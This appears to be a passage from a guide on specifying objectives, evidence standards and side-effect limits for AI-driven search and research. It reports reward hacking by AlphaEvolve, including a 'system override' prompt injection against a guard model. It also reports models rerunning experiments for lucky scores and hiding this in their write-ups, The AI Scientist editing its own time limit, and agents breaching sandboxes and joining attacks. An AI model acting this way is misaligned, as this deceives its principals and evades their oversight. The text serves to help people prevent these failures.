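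Another search was for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distances from it. Squeezing vertices together makes the distances nearly equal without solving the problem. The group therefore fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so that squeezing no longer improved the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distances from it, but none with four.

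When nearly every candidate fails, a smooth score can guide a search better than a count. Seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can be arranged so that each touches all the others. Counting the touching pairs would give almost every arrangement a score of zero, even after a small improvement. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the evaluator added up (2 − distance)² over all pairs. This sum falls steadily as the cylinders approach the right positions. AlphaEvolve reduced it to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the sum below 0.003, which suggests but does not prove that seven is the maximum.

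The smooth score created a loophole, because nearly parallel cylinders can appear to touch extremely far away, where rounding errors are large. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100. A principal who replaces a count with a smoother score should expect to add similar conditions, and should keep the original count as the acceptance criterion.

Evaluators that contain a language model have other weaknesses. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The programs came to phrase their questions so that the replies revealed it. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" stopped this, although many of the answers were wrong. In a logic puzzle, cheap models played guards who might lie. The programs found a perfect strategy, but the models misinterpreted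 its convoluted questions, and the average prize was $83 out of a possible $110. AlphaEvolve eventually reached $110 with a question that announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The puzzle's rules did not forbid this because nobody had anticipated that a question might change a guard's behavior.

### Circuits tested on real hardware

Measuring a physical object avoids calculation errors, but each test takes place in one setting, and the design may depend on that setting. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary search that designed a circuit on a chip whose connections can be reconfigured by software. The evaluator loaded each candidate onto a real chip and measured how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, the search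 took just over 4,000 generations. The final circuit's output was zero volts for the lower tone and five volts for the higher one.

The circuit occupied only 100 of the chip's cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the working part, yet the circuit performed worse when their values were fixed, so they must have influenced it by some physical route other than the wiring. The circuit's behaviour also depended on the temperature and on its position on the chip.

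The unstated condition was the operating range, meaning the temperatures, supply voltages and individual chips for which the circuit had to work. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) also omitted this range, and it reports circuits whose frequencies changed with the temperature and with the piece of silicon. The circuits also met their target by running at a multiple of the wanted frequency, which the measurement could not distinguish from the target, much as cos(20πx) looks constant when sampled at multiples of 0.1.

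A principal can require each candidate to work on three chips at three temperatures and score it by the worst of the nine results. Each evaluation then takes nine times as long, and the requirement may rule out the most efficient designs. Thompson's circuit was very efficient partly because the search could use physical effects that engineers normally avoid. For a single device that stays in one laboratory, it might be better to specify only one chip and one temperature.

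*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. One of the evolved circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby equipment and passed them on as its output. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes an account in which exhaustive tests identified a long track on the circuit board as the antenna. The evaluator measured only the output, and nobody had specified that the circuit must generate the signal itself, in isolation from its surroundings.

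Bird and Layzell valued the result, arguing that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can build new kinds of sensor, and that this is hard to reproduce in simulation. Their argument supports leaving the environment unconstrained when the principal wants a sensor, but for a principal who wants an oscillator, a test inside a shielded box would immediately show that the circuit was acting as a radio.

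A simulated circuit cannot pick up signals from a neighbouring computer, because the simulator does not include one. But a simulator has errors that the searcher can exploit, and they may be hard to see. *MiraBench* (2026) tests learned simulators for robots, which predict the results of a sequence of actions. Some showed an "optimism bias", predicting success for actions that should have failed. In the most dangerous cases, the predictions were so realistic that no measure of quality could distinguish them from correct ones. Larger models made more realistic-looking predictions but were no more sensitive to the actions. A principal should therefore include actions that are known to fail when testing such a simulator. Otherwise, a search for robot behaviour would be rewarded for failed actions that the simulator predicts will succeed.

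### Molecules scored by a learned model

Drug designers often use a machine-learning model to predict whether a molecule will act on a target, and have a generator search for molecules with high predictions. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether the generators were exploiting quirks of the scoring model. They split each dataset of tested molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers:

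1. The first learned from one half and supplied the score that the generator tried to raise.
2. The second learned from the same half with a different random seed. A molecule that scored well on the first classifier but not on this one would be exploiting an accident of the model.
3. The third learned from the other half. A low score here would point to an accident of the data.

The generators had no access to the two control scores. During the search, the optimised score kept rising, while the control scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the scoring model, and proposed stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

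Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, doubted this explanation. They set aside some real molecules before training and found that the three classifiers already disagreed about them. In one dataset, the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the third. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules, of which as few as 40 were active. The search might only have widened this existing disagreement. When Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and began the search from molecules like those in the training data, the large gap disappeared.

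This weakens the claim that optimisation itself caused the gap, though Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases. Their result suggests an easy precaution, which is to check before the search that equally accurate models agree about the highest-scoring molecules. A principal with plenty of data can also use Renz and colleagues' remedy, but it requires holding back a large part of the data, which may otherwise leave too little to train a good scoring model.

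Renz and colleagues had also reported that many of the molecules were unstable or impossible to make, and the reply did not resolve this problem. Even when all three classifiers agreed, one generator produced chains of repeated rings and sulphur–sulphur bonds that no medicinal chemist would want. The unstated condition here was synthesisability. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) points out that a computed score is worthless if nobody can make the molecule and test it.

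Physics-based scores can fail in the same way. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), a generator that optimised only the docking score produced greasy, carbon-rich molecules. Docking programs rate such molecules highly, but they tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. The researchers then expanded the objective to include a program that plans synthesis routes.

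A principal can wait until the end of the search to discard molecules that cannot be made, but according to the 2020 study on synthesisability, few or none may be left, and those may score poorly. Adding a rough estimate of synthesisability to the objective increased the share of makeable compounds among the top candidates. *MolecureAI*, a drug-discovery system built on a language model, likewise includes the properties to avoid in its instructions for each round instead of relying on a filter afterwards. As in the mass and stress example, guidance during the search does not replace a hard check at the end. Here, the check is whether a chemist accepts the synthesis route.

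If the specification does not define how constraints rank against the score, the AI will decide. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) found that its trained models nearly always chose the molecule with the best score as their final submission. The rare exceptions were mostly molecules with a worse score that satisfied the constraints better. With these molecules, the models decided how to trade score against constraints, although a chemist may well have preferred the same result.

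### Several objectives and the trade-off curve

A principal may be unable to say in advance how much of one property is worth giving up for another. In *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for molecule generators, a genetic algorithm achieved the best scores, while a neural network scored slightly lower but produced compounds of considerably higher quality. Which is better depends on how much the principal values compound quality relative to score.

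Small changes in weights can reverse a close decision. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests how well AI models find drug targets in simulated patient data and combines several measures into a score out of 100. Removing one component worth ten points left the overall ranking of the nine models unchanged, but cut Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.6 points to 0.9. At one of the research budgets tested, their order reversed, though the uncertainty was wide.

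The alternative is to ask for the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. It contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on one objective without doing worse on another. In the mass and stress example, if the limit of 100 were only a preference, the curve would include a mass of 5 with a stress of 200, a mass of 10 with 100, and a mass of 20 with 50. Before choosing, the principal could then see how much each extra unit of mass reduces the stress.

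Running the search several times with different weights does not always recover the curve. Consider three designs for which low mass and low noise are both desirable:

| Design | Mass | Noise | Total, equal weights | Total, mass counted twice | Total, noise counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both measures, and many people would choose C as the compromise, but no pair of weights gives C the best score. C beats A only if the weight on mass is less than 0.8 times the weight on noise, and it beats B only if the weight on noise is less than 0.8 times the weight on mass. These conditions cannot both be true. The curve in the triangle problem has bulges of this kind, so weighted sums would have missed most of it. Scoring the area under the whole curve avoided this.

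Mapping a whole region can also reveal a principal's mistake. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to find all the pairs (α, β) for which an inequality holds. They thought they knew the region and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out every pair outside it. AlphaEvolve could not rule out some of those pairs, and the group realised that they had overlooked one of their conditions. They then conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

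A trade-off curve is better when the objectives have no agreed exchange rate, the evaluator can measure each one reliably, and someone has time to choose. Fixed weights are better when the exchange rate is known, such as the price of fuel per kilogram carried, or when a system must choose thousands of times without a person. Adding objectives soon makes the curve unwieldy. Among 1,000 random candidates, an average of about seven are on the curve with two independent objectives, and about 29 with three. It therefore makes sense to keep two or three objectives and turn the other requirements into hard constraints. The search can still sacrifice any quality that is neither an objective nor a constraint, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

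### Margins, physical tests and range of validity

An optimised design usually lies right at the limit of a constraint, as the part with m = 10 does, so even a small error in the evaluator can put it over. The limit therefore needs a safety margin, which should grow with the size of the search. Suppose a simulator's stress predictions have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 5%, and the searcher picks the lowest prediction among 100 designs with the same true stress. On average that prediction is about 12.5% too low, so a part with a predicted stress of 100 would have a true stress of about 114. If the true limit is 100, a principal who expects 100 such designs should set the limit on predicted stress at about 87. The margin may need to be larger still if the searcher deliberately looks for the simulator's weak points.

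The specification should name the physical tests before the search starts, and those tests should be run under different conditions from the search. For a circuit, this means testing it on another chip, in another room and with nearby equipment switched off. For a molecule, it means making the compound and measuring its activity. Building several finalists from different parts of the trade-off curve is safer than building only the top scorer, because similar designs may share the same flaw. The amount of testing needed depends on the use. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* sets a higher minimum level of validation for generating new molecules than for exploring protein structures, and a still higher one for choosing doses for patients.

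The range of validity covers both the conditions in which the result must work and the candidates for which the evaluator is reliable. The evaluator has to test the full range of those conditions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile an n × n grid that worked for every n, but scored its answers only when n was a perfect square. It found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares but performed inconsistently for other values of n. In another problem, it seemed to improve on a known growth rate for sets of numbers, but the group concluded that the improvement came from testing relatively small sets and would become negligible as the sets grew.

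Learned scoring models are reliable only near their training data. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023) notes that a search often gives the model unrealistic molecules far outside that range. Generators also have limits. *HybridMolGen*, which designs molecules to meet several property targets, met them in only 68.4% of cases for molecules heavier than 500 daltons and 62.3% for extreme targets. A specification can state such limits as numbers, such as a maximum weight and a minimum similarity to measured molecules. It should also state whether the searcher must discard a candidate outside these limits or may submit it for a physical test, since an unfamiliar molecule could be a model error or the discovery the principal wanted.

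## Setting the standard of evidence before automated experiments

Lean's kernel can settle whether a proof is valid, but no evaluator can settle whether a drug works or whether one training method beats another. Experimental measurements contain some error, so a searcher that runs enough experiments will eventually get an impressive result from a worthless candidate. The principal therefore has to decide in advance what evidence will count and how often the searcher may look at the data.

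### Chance findings in a large search

Scientists usually compare a result with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Many fields accept a result when p is below 0.05, so each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. A searcher that tests 200 true null hypotheses will produce an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 29,000.

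Keeping the highest score has the same effect. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all worthless and their scores are normally distributed noise. The highest score will average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A single worthless candidate chosen in advance would score that high less than once in 1,000 tries. Even when candidates really differ, the winner's score overstates its quality on average. If the real differences are as large as the noise, only half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

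The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 200 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted hypotheses to at most a chosen level q, if the tests are independent. For m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

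Suppose a searcher tests 220 hypotheses, of which 20 are real effects, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 level. The average results are roughly as follows:

| Rule | Real effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | 16 | 10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.05 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni is the better choice when the principal will act on a single result and a mistake would have serious consequences. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening stage, where later experiments can rule out the few false positives. Both corrections require counting every test, including those the searcher ran and abandoned. A searcher that tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05, and a report that contains only that result will look sound.

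### Held-out data under repeated queries

Held-out data, like hidden tests for code, give an unbiased check the first time a searcher uses them, but with repeated use the searcher can infer the answers from the scores. Suppose the principal holds back 2,500 cases whose yes-or-no answers were set by coin toss, so no method can predict new cases with better than 50% accuracy. A searcher submits 1,000 random sets of guesses and learns only the score of each set. It then flips every guess in the sets that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all the sets on each case. The resulting answers score about 69% on the held-out cases but still 50% on new ones.

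Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack in *The Ladder*, a paper on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. A searcher who keeps every change that raises the held-out score leaks the same information, even without intending to. A Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests would not help, because the searcher built the final vote from the scores, so it is not one of 1,001 hypotheses fixed in advance.

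Blum and Hardt's remedy, also called the Ladder, displays only the best score so far. A new submission changes the display only if it beats the displayed score by more than a fixed step, and the Ladder then rounds the new score to the nearest step. With a step of five percentage points, the first random submission in the example would almost certainly appear as 50%. A later one would need to score above 55%, five standard deviations better than chance, so the searcher would learn practically nothing from the other 999. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed score grows very slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, the Ladder doesn't show real improvements smaller than the step.

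Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, let the searcher ask about any average over the data, such as the correlation between two variables. The searcher can examine the training data freely, but an algorithm stands between it and the held-out data:

1. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, which tells the searcher very little about the held-out data.
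3. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the held-out data are closed.

The held-out set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the allowance, so a searcher can ask a very large number of questions as long as it seldom overfits. The Ladder is simpler and is enough when the searcher only needs to know whether it has beaten its own best result. Neither method helps if the searcher can open the held-out file or if the held-out cases differ from those the principal cares about. When data are plentiful, a fresh set that the searcher never queries is safer than either method.

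### Four failures in AI scientist systems

Some AI systems carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a successor to the system that edited its own time limit. They invented a task that could not have been in the training data of either system's language models. A hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, for example by requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, and the system has to develop a classifier that predicts whether a sequence will be accepted.

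For each of four possible failures, Luo and colleagues designed an experiment that would expose it.

- **Easy benchmarks.** The system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which differed in difficulty. They had random names and appeared in random order, each with the best score that anyone had supposedly achieved on it.
- **Leaked test data.** Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest classifier could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers.
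- **Flattering metrics.** The task came with two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. Flipped labels made one of them look worse.
- **Selection on test results.** From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results and left the rest alone. A system that ignored test results would keep choosing the same experiment.

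| Failure | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | Chose the first four in the list in 82% of runs, whatever their difficulty | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, against 18% when the prompt omitted the best known scores |
| Leaked test data | None, but 2 of 20 runs used part of the data or invented new data | None, but 5 of 20 runs did the same |
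| Flattering metrics | No sign of it, but the choice depended on which metric came first in the prompt | No sign of it, but 16 of 40 runs reported neither metric |
| Selection on test results | Chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after | 82% before and 31.5% after |

Replacing the data did damage similar to looking at the test answers, which neither system did. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a test in which at least a fifth of the labels were wrong. The resulting papers sometimes did not disclose that the system had used other data. The principal can prevent such replacement by having a fixed program load the full dataset and compute the score.

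The reversal experiment gave the clearest evidence of a fault. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but it did so in 49% of trials afterwards. This behaviour is partly defensible, because a high validation score with a terrible test score is a warning sign, and a careful researcher might also avoid that experiment. But once test results influence the choice, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen method works. The system should receive test results only after it has submitted its final method.

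Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to find the four failures in finished projects, half of which were flawed. With only the paper to read, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, an audit of 100 projects would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag 27, so a person would still have to check each flagged project.

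### Reruns and overstated write-ups

More capable models can still exploit noise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Each model had to beat a strong existing baseline by inventing a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen.

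When the two models struggled to make progress, they both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods those mechanisms drew on.

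Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. They put Sol's at 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but at only 15% after allowing for its slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. They could not tell how far the reruns reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, the principal can remove the incentive to rerun by fixing the number of runs per method and scoring the average. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten is about 1.5 points too high on average. The mean of all ten has no such bias, and its standard error is 0.3 points.

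Repeated runs are a safeguard against overstated results. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports an audit of Fable's attempts to speed up the training of an image classifier. The auditors reran the solution 200 times and separated the real speed-up from the part due to specification gaming.

### Fair baselines for evolutionary search

A gain also depends on what the principal compares it with. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary search methods that use the same kind of loop as AlphaEvolve. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, whereas published comparisons often use a single run. On a task about cheap data transfers, EvoX came last of the three methods when each had one run and first when each had 40.

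More runs also gave the methods more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. In a task about scheduling 100 database transactions, the best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored more than four times as high as any rival by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99. The evaluator checked that the schedule contained no repeats, but not that it included every transaction.

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved and colleagues point out that earlier studies gave both approaches the same number of programs. But generating an evolved program takes about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because its prompt contains earlier programs. With equal tokens and the exploits removed,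 evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. The margin was 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible.

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of accounting, but their figures suggest that exploits matter more. After they removed the exploits, the average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Removing one exploit reduced AdaEvolve's lead in transaction scheduling from a factor of five to about 3%. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and independent sampling had levelled off, so longer searches might favour evolution. A principal should give the baseline the same total resources as the new method and apply the same checks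 to both.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Fair statistics do not help if nobody has defined what the experiment must show. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were crystals that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on the scientific literature proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction.

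A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared each measured pattern with patterns calculated from crystal models, then adjusted the matching models to improve the fit, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The laboratory stopped working on a target material once the software estimated that the material made up more than half of the product.

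In *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including two that the Berkeley researchers had made by reprocessing samples by hand, and concluded that none was a new material. Their first objection was that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable enough to identify the products. Their second was that the predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal, although in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered crystal may be a material that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

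Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied to early criticism on LinkedIn. He presented new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, but conceded that a human could refine the diffraction data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In a formal *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive.

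The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. In each of the 36 cases, only a model that included the target fitted the measured pattern well, though many samples also contained prominent by-products. The two sides may agree about many of the samples, because a known, partly disordered compound is a success under the corrected definition but not a discovery.

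That definition is reasonable, since the calculations cannot represent disorder, but it would have been more convincing if stated before the experiments. A principal could have specified at the start which structures count as the target, how pure the sample must be, and which databases of known materials, including disordered ones, the searcher must check before calling a compound new. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) suggests pairing every claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. A robotic laboratory might report that it made its targets under stated criteria, and add that the evidence does not show the targets are new to science.

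### What to fix, and how exploration stays free

Suppose a principal wants an additive that helps a battery keep its capacity, and lets a searcher screen 1,000 of them. The standard of evidence could read as follows:

| Item | Entry in the specification |
|---|---|
| Family of hypotheses | Each of up to five finalists increases the capacity that a cell retains |
| Primary measure | Percentage of the initial capacity left after 500 charging cycles |
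| Exclusions | Only cells that fail a leak test before the first cycle |
| Baseline | Cells without the additive, from the same batches and on the same equipment |
| Number of attempts | Five confirmatory comparisons, each at the 0.01 level, with 32 cells per group |
| Log | Every additive, cell and analysis, recorded by software that the searcher cannot edit |
| Replication | A second laboratory repeats each successful comparison with newly made cells |

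With 32 cells per group, an additive that raises retention by one standard deviation would pass about nine times in ten. The rule on exclusions is meant to stop the searcher from producing a difference from noise by discarding cells after seeing the results. The log has to include failures so that people can count the attempts and find out why a finalist was chosen.

The primary measure deserves the most thought, because replication cannot fix a bad one. Moskowitz's *The Immortal Killifish Problem* describes a trial of two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing them seemed sensible, and the trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died from arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. A battery's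 capacity after 500 cycles is also a proxy if the principal cares about ten years of use in a car, so the specification should require a test of whether it predicts performance over those ten years.

Nobody can state the hypothesis before an open-ended search, such as one into why some tumour cells survive a drug, so the AI only has to fix it before the confirmatory experiment. Until then, it can change its methods, try different measures and follow up anything odd, as long as the log records it. It then writes down the hypothesis, the predicted result and the planned analysis before testing the hypothesis on fresh cells.

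This separation also allows a less strict significance threshold. If the battery search relied on the screening data alone, a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 additives would require a p-value below 0.00005. Testing the finalists in new cells requires correcting for only five comparisons, so a p-value below 0.01 is enough. These tests take extra material and time, which may be difficult to provide if samples are scarce. If a finalist fails, the searcher can go back to exploring, but its next confirmation needs new cells and uses another of the five attempts.

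## Limits on side effects, resources and access

An acceptance criterion applies to the candidate that the searcher returns, and it gives the same verdict however the searcher got there. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof from a searcher that had taken over a hospital's computers to find it. A better criterion would not help, because the damage is not part of the proof. The principal therefore has to set separate limits on what the searcher does along the way:

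- **Changes:** which files, machines, records or materials it may alter or destroy.
- **Reach:** which networks, accounts, data and other agents it may read or contact.
- **Spending:** how much computation, money, time or material it may use.
- **Sending:** what may leave the search, such as messages, web forms, uploaded code and published results.

A searcher can respect some of these limits and still do harm. For example, a searcher with read-only access to patient records cannot change them, but it could post them on a public website. Sending data needs particular care because the principal cannot recall a published file the way they can restore a deleted one from a backup.

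### Two measures of side effects

A searcher cannot literally obey the simplest side-effect limit, "do the task and change nothing else", because even saving a result changes a disk. Researchers have proposed two measures that instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions remove or alter possibilities.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can still get to each possible state of its environment. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state z, and let γ be a discount factor of at most 1. The reachability R(x; z) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any course of action can achieve. It is 1 if the agent is already in z and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in state s, when the baseline for comparison is state b, is

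d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states z. Only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a workspace can hold an old log, an output file, both or neither, which gives four possible states. The searcher can write or remove the output in one step. It can delete the log in one step but cannot restore it. Let γ be 0.9, and let the baseline be the untouched workspace, which has the log but no output. Writing the output moves two states one step further away, for a penalty of 0.0475. Deleting the log makes two states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.475, ten times as much.

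Attainable utility preservation, the method of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at what the agent could still achieve. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. The method compares each action with a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing:

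adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent can be penalized for acquiring an administrator's password. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that counting both helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to preserve or manipulate particular abilities.

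In the same workspace, suppose one auxiliary reward gives a point for every step on which the log exists, and another gives a point for every step on which it does not. If the searcher does nothing now, it can still collect 10 points from the first reward, or 9 from the second by deleting the log one step later. If it deletes the log now, it can collect 0 from the first or 10 from the second. The scaled penalty for deleting the log is therefore (10 + 1)/(10 + 9), or about 0.58. Writing the output leaves the 10 and the 9 unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. If deleting the log would be worth 0.3 to the search, the searcher will leave it alone for any λ above about 0.52.

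The principal did not have to say that the log mattered. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards produced cautious, effective behaviour in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. The method protects things the principal never listed, as does freezing the attributes that a proxy omits.

### The choice of baseline

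Both measures need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices can give the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | The agent's effect is the difference from | Possible bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the task began | The agent stops other people from making changes |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
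| Stepwise inaction | The world after doing nothing at this step | The agent has no reason to repair earlier damage |

Suppose a colleague is about to delete the old log because nobody needs it. If side effects are measured against the starting state, the deletion counts against the searcher, which gives it a reason to block her. An inaction baseline, which measures against what would have happened if the searcher had done nothing, removes that reason because she would have deleted the log anyway.

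Now suppose the searcher is rewarded for saving the log from an automatic clean-up that would otherwise delete it. Once the log is saved, states without a log are one step further away than if the searcher had done nothing, so the searcher receives a small penalty under the inaction baseline. It can collect its reward and then delete the log to remove the penalty.

Stepwise inaction avoids this, because deleting the rescued log is a large change compared with leaving it alone at that moment. Attainable utility preservation uses this baseline. However, starting a program that will erase a disk in an hour looks harmless one step later, so the comparison has to extend far enough ahead to include delayed effects. Doing nothing may also be dangerous, for example when a robot arm is holding a flask of acid.

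Neither measure has become standard for language-model agents. Relative reachability sums over every state of the environment, and nobody can list the states of a computer connected to the internet. Attainable utility preservation needs reliable estimates of what an agent could achieve after each possible command, and a command may affect other people's machines in ways the agent never observes. A useful search also changes its surroundings a great deal, so the principal has to choose λ carefully to avoid an agent that does nothing.

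*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tries to make the idea practical by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts λ during use and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee suits frequent, minor mistakes, but it offers much less protection against a single leak of confidential data, because a low long-run rate does not undo the harm from that leak.

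### Cases with missing or unenforced limits

Principals usually state side-effect limits in a prompt or build them into the computer system. Three cases show how those limits can fail.

| Case | What the principal specified | What the principal assumed | What occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | A time limit for each experiment | The system would leave the limit alone | It edited the code that set the limit |
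| OpenAI agents in a security evaluation, July 2026 | Only one method of solving each task would count | The agents could not contact one another, and the tasks had solutions | About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 joined an attack on another company |
| Claude models in security exercises, 2026 | Find a hidden piece of data, without internet access | The environment was cut off from the internet | Models gained access to real organisations' systems in four incidents |

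A timer in a separate program that the experiment code could not modify would have kept The AI Scientist to its time limit.

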